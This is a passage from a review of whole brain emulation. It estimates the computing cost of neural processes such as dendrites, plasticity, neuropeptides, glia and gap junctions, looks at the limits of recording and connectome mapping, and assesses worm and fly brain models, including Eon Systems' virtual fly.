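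Two other considerations push the estimate up. First, the simulated cell was modelled on a rat's. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks of equal width trained on rat and human cells from the upper layers of the cortex, and the human cells were harder to predict at every network depth tried. Second, all of these networks copy a simulation rather than a real neuron. Nobody has been able to record the full pattern of inputs to a neuron in a living brain along with its output, so it is uncertain how much the simulation leaves out.

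Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's project, offered a general argument that dendrites can't add very much computation. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, it can't have more points at which signals combine than it has inputs. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting one operation for each addition and ten for each non-linear step, such as a threshold. A point neuron needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs first combine in ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the increase is about elevenfold.

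The argument is weaker for an event-driven program. If the dendritic branches need updating every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrive, 100 branches per neuron at ten operations each would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s across the brain, hundreds of times more than the 2 × 10¹⁴ or less needed for simple event-driven synapses. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about compute among the processes that determine when a neuron fires.

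### Learning and memory

On the standard view, learning changes the strengths of synapses, and a memory persists as a pattern of stronger and weaker connections. Most neuroscientists in a 2025 survey favoured some version of this view, and a 2014 experiment supports it directly. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues gave rats an artificial fear memory by pairing a shock with light pulses that activated nerve fibres leading to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. A pattern of pulses that weakens synapses then removed the fear response, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it.

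Some researchers suspect that neurons also store memories internally, perhaps in RNA or in chemical marks on DNA. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, by directly stimulating their input fibres. The cells learned to pause their firing after a particular delay, although the stimulation carried no information about the passage of time. The team concluded that the cell itself keeps the timing. In 2018, Alexis Bédécarrats and colleagues injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then reacted more strongly to touch. This was a general increase in sensitivity, so it is weak evidence that RNA holds the content of a memory. The Purkinje result is harder to explain if memories are stored only in synapses, but it concerns one cell type and one simple kind of learning.

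Scientists know even less about the rules by which synapses change in living animals. In the textbook rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one. Much of the evidence for this rule comes from slices of tissue or cultured cells. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in mice running on a treadmill. Synapses there could strengthen even if their input came seconds before or after a burst of activity in the receiving cell. An emulation with only the textbook rule would miss this kind of learning.

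Most known learning rules take little compute. Carlsmith estimates that simple ones take three to five operations per update. A more complex theory by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. It might take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one variable per synapse. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Modeling the growth of new connections would add very little because they grow so slowly. In two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit.

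Emulation would need more computing power if a synapse's internal chemistry kept changing between spikes in a way the program couldn't summarise. Updating every synapse once a millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for each operation in the update, so an update with 100 operations could need up to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

If neurons store memories inside the cell, an emulation could need a lot of memory but only modest processing. Human DNA has roughly 28 million sites that can carry a methyl group, a common chemical mark. Recording a single bit for each site in every neuron would take about 300,000 terabytes, more than 50 times the fast memory of El Capitan. Updating every site once an hour, at ten operations each, would take less than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Few of those sites are likely to hold memories, but a cautious modeller would have to include them all until we know which ones do.

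### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons can communicate without a synapse. Many release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. A connectome doesn't show these signals.

The best place to look for their effects is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a complete wiring diagram. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals spread through the worm's head. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons could be activated one at a time with light and contained a protein that glows when calcium levels rise, which showed when other neurons responded. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms that were immobilised but awake. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible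 pairs in the head, and 1,310 of them passed a strict test for a reliable response.

They then ran the same experiment on a computer model built from the connectome. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones, but assuming the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than using the model's predictions. Part of the problem was that wiring does not reliably show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. When the team chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measured responses, without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor.

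To find out whether signals outside the synapses were responsible, Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. These worms had a smaller proportion of working connections. Fifty-three pairs of neurons communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, and these pairs are probably linked only by signals outside the synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, although neuropeptides are thought to act slowly.

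The experiment is good evidence that neuropeptides carry signals that a connectome would miss. It does not show that they are the main reason the wiring diagram failed, because the model still predicted the mutants poorly. The model's assumptions about how, and how quickly, neurons respond may have been wrong too. The engineered worms were also abnormal, moving at less than a fifth of the usual speed.

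In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) used three sets of data to estimate how many such connections there might be. A laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations showed which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and they kept 92 pairings that respond at low concentrations. Gene activity showed which neurons make each neuropeptide or receptor. They then used anatomy to limit how far the molecules could plausibly travel. Even if the molecules reach only neurons with fibres in the same bundle, this network contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs connected this way also share a chemical synapse.

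This map shows which signals could occur, but not when neurons release a neuropeptide, how much they release, or what it does on arrival. Many of the possible connections may rarely matter. Other chemicals also carry signals outside synapses. Shen, Wen and colleagues (2016) found that GABA, an ordinary neurotransmitter, also affects the worm's movement from outside the synapse (*An extrasynaptic GABAergic signal modulates a pattern of forward movement*). *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* maps a similar network for dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals, but leaves out some receptors for lack of data.

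Humans depend on such signals too. Drugs that block receptors for the neuropeptide orexin treat insomnia, as Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues point out. But the signals may work more slowly in a person than in the worm, because drifting molecules take much longer to cross a human brain than a tiny animal. In mammals a neuropeptide can linger for minutes and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away. Neurons also release neuropeptides sparingly. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of oxytocin, a well-studied example.

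All this means the chemicals take little computation to simulate. Suppose a program divides the brain into about 1.3 billion cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, and tracks the concentrations of 100 chemicals in each cube. Updating every concentration ten times a second, at ten operations per update, takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Letting every neuron respond to all 100 chemicals, at two operations per chemical per update, adds about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Making the cubes ten times narrower would raise the computation for tracking the chemicals to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, still far less than simulating detailed neurons takes.

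The measurements are much harder. A modeller needs to know which of the 100 chemicals each neuron releases, how much activity triggers the release, which receptors other neurons have, and what each receptor does inside the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neuromodulators and neuropeptides across a living brain are still sparse, and that most models leave these chemicals out.

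### Glia

Of all the glia, astrocytes have the strongest case for being included in an emulation. They wrap around synapses and blood vessels, respond to neurotransmitters, and release chemicals that act on neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that when zebrafish larvae swim without moving forward, activity builds up in their astrocytes and then causes them to stop swimming.

In 2025, Alex Chen and colleagues traced the giving-up response in more detail. Noradrenaline, a neuromodulator, activates the astrocytes, which release the molecule ATP. The ATP breaks down into adenosine, which suppresses swimming. The same year, Katheryn Lefton and colleagues studied how noradrenaline weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus. The synapses still weakened when neurons lacked the relevant receptors but not when astrocytes lacked them, so this well-known effect of noradrenaline depends on its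 action on astrocytes.

An emulation might not need separate astrocytes to reproduce the mouse result. If the astrocytes' response depended only on the current level of noradrenaline, the modellers could build it into the rule for the synapse. The zebrafish result is harder to reproduce because the astrocytes keep a record of past failures, which the model would have to store somewhere.

The earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes ten updates a second, which fits the known speed of astrocytes. Their fastest measured responses come about 120 milliseconds after neurons become active, and many others take seconds. But the estimate treats each cell as a single unit, and astrocytes can detect activity at individual synapses. If the model had to calculate an astrocyte's response separately at each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, with ten operations per update, it would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith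 doubts that glia do most of the brain's information processing, partly because a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

### Gap junctions and electric fields

Gap junctions pass current between neurons in less than a millisecond. They can carry signals in both directions and transmit small changes in voltage as well as spikes. In the mouse retina, a network of neurons connected by gap junctions registers the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed.

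Current flows through a gap junction continuously, so a program has to update it at every time step. An ordinary synapse might receive one spike a second, while a gap junction needs 1,000 updates a second even with fairly long steps of a millisecond. Gap junctions could therefore be a thousand times rarer than synapses and still require as much computation. Nobody has a reliable count of them for the human brain. If there were 10¹², one for every hundred synapses on the low estimate, they would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at three operations per update. That is at least fifteen times as much as simple event-driven synapses need, but it would add less than 1% to the five-compartment model. The chips would also have to exchange voltages at every step, unless the program kept neurons joined by gap junctions on the same chip.

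Active neurons also create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues cut a slice of hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity could still cross the gap when the pieces lay close together. Cancelling the electric field blocked the wave. But the fields usually change a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, and a neuron may need a rise of about 15 millivolts to spike. The experiment used tissue in a dish, and in a living brain constant background activity may overwhelm so small an effect. The fields could still shift the timing of a spike in a neuron that was already about to fire.

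The computing power needed to include the fields depends on how finely they vary. Calculating them in cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, 1,000 times a second and at 100 operations per cube, would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide, roughly the size of a cell body, would take 10¹⁷, and if differences over a thousandth of a millimetre mattered, it would take 10²⁰. Carlsmith reports that two experts expected the coarsest calculation to be enough, because the fields come from and act on large groups of neurons.

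### Quantum proposals

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. Penrose also argues that the process is not computable, in which case no ordinary computer could emulate it, however powerful. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in 2000 that a warm brain would destroy such states within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas neurons take milliseconds or longer to act. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated that the states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a spike. Few neuroscientists accept the proposal, and no experiment has shown that behaviour depends on such quantum states.

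### Mechanisms nobody has found

Carlsmith also considers variations in spike shape and the possibility that blood flow influences neurons, and he mentions other candidates that he did not investigate. There may be more that nobody has thought to look for.

We can still calculate how much computation an undiscovered process would have to add to change the hardware requirement. For the five-compartment model to need ten times as much computation, a process inside neurons would have to add about 40 million operations per neuron per second. A slow process, updated ten times a second, would add that much only if each update took 4 million operations. A fast process at synapses would need only four operations per update, assuming 10¹⁵ synapses updated every millisecond.

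Slow, diffuse signals, even undiscovered ones, therefore usually take little computation. They are hard to measure because they leave little trace in the anatomy and their effects depend on the chemistry of each receiving cell. The unknowns that would greatly increase the computing requirements are mostly fast and local: how dendrites combine their inputs, any synaptic chemistry that needs continuous updating, gap junctions if they are common, and electric fields if they matter at very small scales. Memory stored in molecules is an exception, since it could change slowly and still need far more space than El Capitan's fast memory provides.

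## Can the missing facts about a human brain be measured?

Neuroscientists can map the structure of preserved dead brain tissue or record activity in a living brain. Mapping every synapse in a human brain would be a huge industrial project, but it mostly requires more machines and better software. Recording every neuron in a living human brain is probably impossible with any existing or foreseeable method.

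An emulation needs both kinds of facts, but they don't all have to come from the same brain. A person's wiring and synaptic strengths exist only in that person's brain. The rules by which a type of neuron fires, or a type of synapse changes, are probably similar from one person to the next, so researchers could learn them from other people or from animals. The difficulty of recording neural activity therefore rules out emulation only if a structural map of one brain, combined with rules learned elsewhere, can't predict what its neurons do.

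### Recording living brains

The methods that record the most neurons at once use light. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a glowing protein like the one in the roundworm experiments, and watch the neurons through a window in the skull. In mice they have recorded up to a million neurons at a time, a little over 1% of the brain, but at only two images a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes.

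Brain tissue scatters light, so even the most penetrating microscopes can image no deeper than about 1.3 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. The genetic changes are also a serious ethical and practical barrier in people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, even in small animals. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the neurons in the roundworm.

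Researchers can record single neurons in people only with electrodes, usually during brain surgery. One team recorded 596 neurons in eight patients. Each recording lasted 10 to 20 minutes and captured at most about 100 neurons from one probe. At 100 neurons per probe, recording a whole brain would require 860 million probes, and inserting that many would destroy the brain. MRI covers the entire brain without surgery, but each point in a detailed scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood-flow signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

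The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has historically doubled about every five years. At that rate, going from 100 human neurons to all 86 billion would take almost 150 years. Progress in animals has recently been faster, but mainly because of optical methods that don't work in people.

The limits on light do not apply to ultrasound, so the evidence Zanichelli and colleagues give is too weak to support their claim that complete recordings of the human brain are "permanently out of reach". Engineers have proposed "neural dust", implants 50 to 100 micrometres wide that would draw power from ultrasound and send signals back by reflecting it. Early versions have worked in the nerves and muscles of rodents. But one implant per neuron, each a cube 50 micrometres wide, would take up about nine times the volume of the brain, so each implant would have to record many neurons.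 Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that ultrasound might eventually allow whole-brain recording in animals as large as mice.

Even a complete recording would leave some facts undetermined. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, an experimenter has to stimulate one neuron and see whether the other responds. Researchers can do this with light in genetically altered animals, but they cannot do it to chosen single neurons in a living person.

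### Mapping dead brains

Preserved tissue does not move or need to be kept alive, so technicians can cut it into pieces, divide the pieces among thousands of microscopes, and take years to image them.

The images have to be extremely sharp because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres wide. They usually stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin sections and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. A millimetre of axon can run through 50,000 images, so even a rare error can attach it to the wrong cell.

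The largest human sample mapped in this way is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. The sample contained about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the map of each neuron, and had finished only 104 cells when the team released the data. The table compares the sample with a whole brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, assuming the same correction time per neuron.

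| | 2024 sample | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Neurons | about 16,000 | 86 billion |
| Image data | 1.4 petabytes | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes |
| Time to correct every neuron | 56,000 hours | 300 billion hours |

The sample is about 0.00009% of the brain's volume, a little less than a millionth. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is roughly right, and would be correct for one cubic millimetre of a large brain. The second is about 90 times too low, perhaps because someone added a percentage sign to the fraction, which is roughly 0.000001.

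Storing the images is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. They would take up 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, at least an eighth of one estimate of the world's digital storage in 2025. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would leave 16,000 to 22,000 petabytes, and a large commercial data centre can already hold several thousand.

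Taking the images is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues quote an estimate that imaging a human brain in ten years would take 30,000 electron microscopes, which agrees with their own figures for current machines. The fastest use 91 electron beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a human brain has 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, so imaging it in a decade would take 19,000 to 38,000 of these machines. Advanced instruments cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. Maintenance costs about as much again every three to five years.

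Correcting the tracing would be impossible at present speeds. It would take an estimated three hundred billion hours, which is the full-time work of 150 million people for a year. If 10,000 people had ten years, they could spend about eight seconds on each neuron. The true number of hours could be lower, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, or higher, because the sample was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick and most neurons' branches would have extended beyond it.

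### How quickly mapping is getting cheaper

In 2018, tracing a fruit fly neuron by hand took an average of 11.2 hours. A later project on the fly's brain used automated tracing and needed only 19 minutes of human correction per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping a neuron, including preparation and imaging, fell from $16,500 for the roundworm's first connectome in 1986 to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, adjusted for inflation.

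The 2025 project's lower bound for the cost of a human project is $10 billion, or about 12 cents per neuron. To fit that budget, costs would have to fall more than 800-fold from the zebrafish figure, compared with a 165-fold fall over the past four decades. Mammals are also harder to map than fish or flies. Correcting just the local branches of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours, which costs about $400 even at $10 an hour.

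Artificial intelligence is improving this part of the work faster than any other. As late as 2023, human correction was estimated to make up more than 95% of the cost of electron-microscope mapping. The newest tracing methods that Zanichelli and colleagues describe cut the most important errors tenfold or more and bring the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Even if the time fell tenfold from 3.5 hours, a human brain would still need 30 billion hours of correction, so the software would have to work with almost no human help.

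Expansion microscopy, a newer way of taking the images, doesn't need an electron microscope. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's parts apart, so that a light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. In 2025, Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used a method called LICONN to expand pieces of mouse brain 16-fold in each direction. They could distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres apart in depth, and trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopes.

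LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 89,000 microscopes, more than electron microscopy would need. But LICONN used a standard light microscope that was not built for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels about 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, although its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a microscope that combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's level of detail. If engineers could, about 1,600 of them could image a human brain in ten years, and at ExA-SPIM's price they would cost $280 million to $400 million.

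The tissue would be hard to handle at this scale. A 16-fold expansion in each direction multiplies volume by about 4,100, so a whole brain would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel. Technicians usually expand sections less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, and they have not solved uneven swelling or variation between batches in large volumes.

Another approach makes tracing errors less damaging. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make neurons in a living mouse produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which act as barcodes. If software loses an axon at a damaged section, it can look for the same combination on the other side. This made automated tracing eight times as accurate in a small piece of mouse hippocampus. To use it on a person, doctors would have to deliver the genes for these proteins to nearly all neurons before death, but the best method of delivering genes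 through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells.

The mouse will be the main test of whether these methods work in mammals. The largest complete volume so far, from the MICrONS collaboration, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 of those neurons. Two larger projects each aim to map about ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the mouse brain. One, led from Harvard, appeared to lose support when the US National Institutes of Health changed its funding priorities in early 2025, but the work seems to be continuing. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect a complete mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. A human brain is 2,400 to 3,000 times larger than a mouse brain.

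### From structure to function

The roundworm experiments showed that a wiring diagram is a poor guide to how neurons affect one another. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can also behave differently because they have different ion channels, and electron microscopes show very little of this chemistry. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT interviewed by the McGovern Institute, proposes supplementing the wiring diagram with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the entire animal as it behaves.

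Some of the missing values are reflected in the anatomy. In 2021, Simone Holler and colleagues measured how strongly one pyramidal cell affected another in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find and measure the synapses between the same two cells. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was roughly linear. Modellers could therefore estimate the strengths of such synapses from images of dead tissue.

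The same experiment showed that a single strength value does not fully describe a synapse. The team calculated that synapses had an average of at least 2.7 sites for releasing neurotransmitter, so a synapse could release varying amounts in response to a spike rather than all or nothing. The experiment covered only one kind of connection in one region of the mouse brain. It did not show whether size predicts strength equally well elsewhere, or how to infer a neuron's ion channels or learning rules.

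Chemical labels could supply some of this information. LICONN can mark proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a related technique has shown more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Tavakoli and colleagues also trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which would reduce the number of labels needed. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from connected neurons and then mapping the receptors at their synapses, to find the smallest set of labels that predicts how the synapses behave.

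One proposal is to learn the relationship between structure and function in animals small enough to measure completely. Researchers would record a worm, fish or fly while stimulating its neurons, then preserve the same animal and map its wiring and chemistry. They would train a model to predict each neuron's responses from its structure, and test it on neurons or animals left out of its training. If the model worked, they could apply it to a structural map of a much larger brain and check its predictions against the few recordings available from that brain.

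The plan is weakest where it applies rules learned in one species to another. A rule that holds for fly neurons may not hold for human ones, and even mice differ from primates in basic ways. In one comparison, macaque neurons received between a fifth and a half as many synapses as mouse neurons. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse and then mapped the same tissue, which helps with part of this problem. Human tissue from surgery can help with the rest. Researchers can keep slices alive, inject current into single cells and measure how they respond, and could then map the same cells. But surgeons remove tissue only from places where the patient's treatment requires it, so these slices don't sample the brain evenly.

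Learning is a separate difficulty because a structural map shows a brain at one moment. It may record how strong a synapse was, but not how the next day's experience would have changed it. The methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't map the same brain twice. They have to work out how synapses change by studying living animals and brain slices, then assume that the same rules apply to the mapped brain.

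### Would a preserved brain still hold its memories?

The case for mapping a particular person's brain depends on whether memories survive in its structure. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that about 70% favoured the standard view that memory lies in neural connections and their strengths. The respondents did not agree on which physical features one would have to capture, or in how much detail.

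The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that someone could, in theory, extract long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and the chance that someone could, in theory, create an emulation from a preserved brain. The median was about 40% for each. The median respondent expected emulation of a roundworm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. That is much later than the "few decades" that Schons and the Allen Institute expect.

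The 40% figure is substantial, but it reflects opinion about an experiment nobody has done. People who chose to answer may also have been more interested in the idea than their colleagues. Memory specialists did not give clearly different answers from other neuroscientists, which suggests existing memory research does little to settle the question.

### Building with incomplete measurements

Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at Warwick and Fudan University start from what people can measure rather than from a complete map of the brain. Their review, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* (*Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*), sets out a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which the University of Warwick describes in *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026). The scale links how faithful a model can be with three properties of the measurements behind it: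 how fine they are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether researchers can update them as the brain changes. The number of simulated neurons does not determine a model's place on the scale, so the Fudan simulation's 86 billion neurons would do little to raise its position.

No present method produces a map that is detailed, covers the whole brain and can be updated. A complete electron microscope map would be detailed, but it couldn't be updated because making it destroys the brain. MRI can scan a whole living brain repeatedly, but it is far too coarse. The team therefore proposes combining methods. Electron microscopes would map small regions in detail, broader surveys would supply the typical mix of cell types and circuits, and, according to the University of Warwick, an MRI scan would tie these together for one individual.

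Such a model might help in medicine, for instance by predicting how a patient will respond to a treatment. But if particular synapses hold a person's memories, neither the surveys nor the MRI scan would capture them. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model would be closer to a species-generic emulation than an individual one, and only if its circuits reproduced the brain's internal processes.

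Another option is to skip measuring most of the brain's structure. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues, 2024) contrasts detailed models built from anatomy with "embodied digital twins", which learn mainly from recordings of neurons, behaviour and the body. One proposed version would use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict an animal's next neural activity and behaviour from its earlier activity and behaviour. This approach can use existing data and does not require understanding each synapse. But a network that predicts activity well may still be a simulation rather than an emulation. The approach also depends on recordings of single neurons, which are hardest to get from people.

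## What have models of small animals' brains shown about the detail needed?

Researchers can use small animals to test how much detail a brain emulation needs, but they can't yet run this test for humans. Every model of a worm's or a fly's brain leaves something out. If the model still predicts what the animal's neurons and body do, the missing part probably didn't matter for that prediction. The results so far conflict. A very simple model of the fruit fly's brain has correctly predicted the outcome of many experiments, but nobody has built a model of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons, that behaves like the animal in varied situations.

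### The worm

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of it. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began around 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its movements. Its virtual worm can crawl but, unlike real worms, can't yet learn or follow a smell. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm's movements have no effect on its brain. Researchers had directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other species.

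In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model in which the worm's movements and surroundings affect its neurons. It covers 136 neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a virtual body with 96 muscles, and the body moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. When the team deleted the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the simulated worm had trouble moving forward.

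The model also roughly reproduced which neurons tend to be active together in real worms. Its correlations were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). But the team had adjusted the model's synapses to match recordings of this kind of activity, without strictly requiring them to fit the neurotransmitters that the real neurons use. The team had checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, and estimated the values for the other 131 by grouping them with similar cells. Despite its detail, the model has so far produced only one behaviour.

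Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next activity from earlier activity, without modeling the connectome, body or sensory input. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If the errors kept shrinking at the same rate as more data was added, predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm has been hard to emulate mainly because of missing data. The best recordings cover about half its neurons, for minutes at a time. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body twists into shapes no current algorithm can follow. Most worm neurons also produce graded changes in voltage instead of spikes, so modellers can't directly apply what they know about other animals. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two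 worms of the same age, so combining data from many worms adds errors.

Zanichelli and colleagues also found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, although experiments by Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that no synapse connects. The simulations lack both a mechanism that probably matters and most of the measurements they need. Nobody can yet tell which gap does more damage, so the simulations' failure is weak evidence about any single missing detail.

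### The fruit fly

A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues leaves out far more than BAAIWorm but has better wiring data. It contains more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain and over 50 million synapses, all from a complete connectome. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, the same simple point neurons used in the 2025 hardware estimates. The effect of one neuron on another depends only on the number of synapses between them and on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits, which the team inferred from its predicted neurotransmitter. The model has no dendrites, gap junctions or background activity, and it treats dopamine and serotonin, which act as neuromodulators in real flies, as excitatory.

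Shiu and colleagues adjusted a single number, the synapse strength used throughout the brain. They set it so that 100 spikes a second in the sugar-sensing neurons made one motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. This motor neuron helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

They then activated and silenced neurons in the model, mainly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. They compared the results with calcium recordings and with experiments that silenced or stimulated the same neurons in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. They also used the model to find that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

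Adjusting one number could not by itself produce about 149 right answers, so the wiring must carry a lot of information about these behaviours. But the test was narrow. Both circuits are well studied and lead fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement, and the team had set the model's one adjustable number using the feeding circuit. Neurons outside the active pathway stayed silent, whereas a real brain always has background activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, nobody has simulated a fly brain in which all the neurons have their normal background activity. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how a cruder model would have done on the same 164 questions.

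Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled about 45,000 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome gave them the number of synapses, but not how strong each one was or how quickly each neuron responded. They found these values by training the model on frames from a film, adjusting the values for each cell type until a second, smaller network could read the direction and speed of motion from the model's activity.

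The trained model reproduced facts that biologists had already established in living flies. Some of its neurons responded to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker, and the right cell types responded most strongly to motion in one direction. These results depended heavily on giving the model the correct wiring and specifying which synapses excite and which inhibit.

This is encouraging for emulation, because knowing the task replaced many measurements. But the method only works if researchers already know what a circuit is for. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan was supposed to avoid that requirement, and nobody could name the task for much of the human brain. The fly's visual system is also unusually repetitive. The model has 721 columns of similar circuits, so the same few values for each cell type could be used in every column.

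Earlier models suggest that a fly's wiring matters more than detail inside its neurons. Before the complete connectome was available, two teams modelled about 15% of the fly's neurons and guessed many of the connections, for instance from how close neurons lay to each other. Huang and colleagues used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and Higuchi and colleagues used detailed Hodgkin–Huxley ones. Neither model predicted well what particular neurons would do.

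### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that searches a sandpit for banana, stops to clean itself, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

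Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the model by Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. Lappalainen's model supplies the vision, and the body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these, while Eon uses two for steering and one for forward speed. It passes the commands to controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies.

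Eon set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. It calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. It also acknowledges that learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

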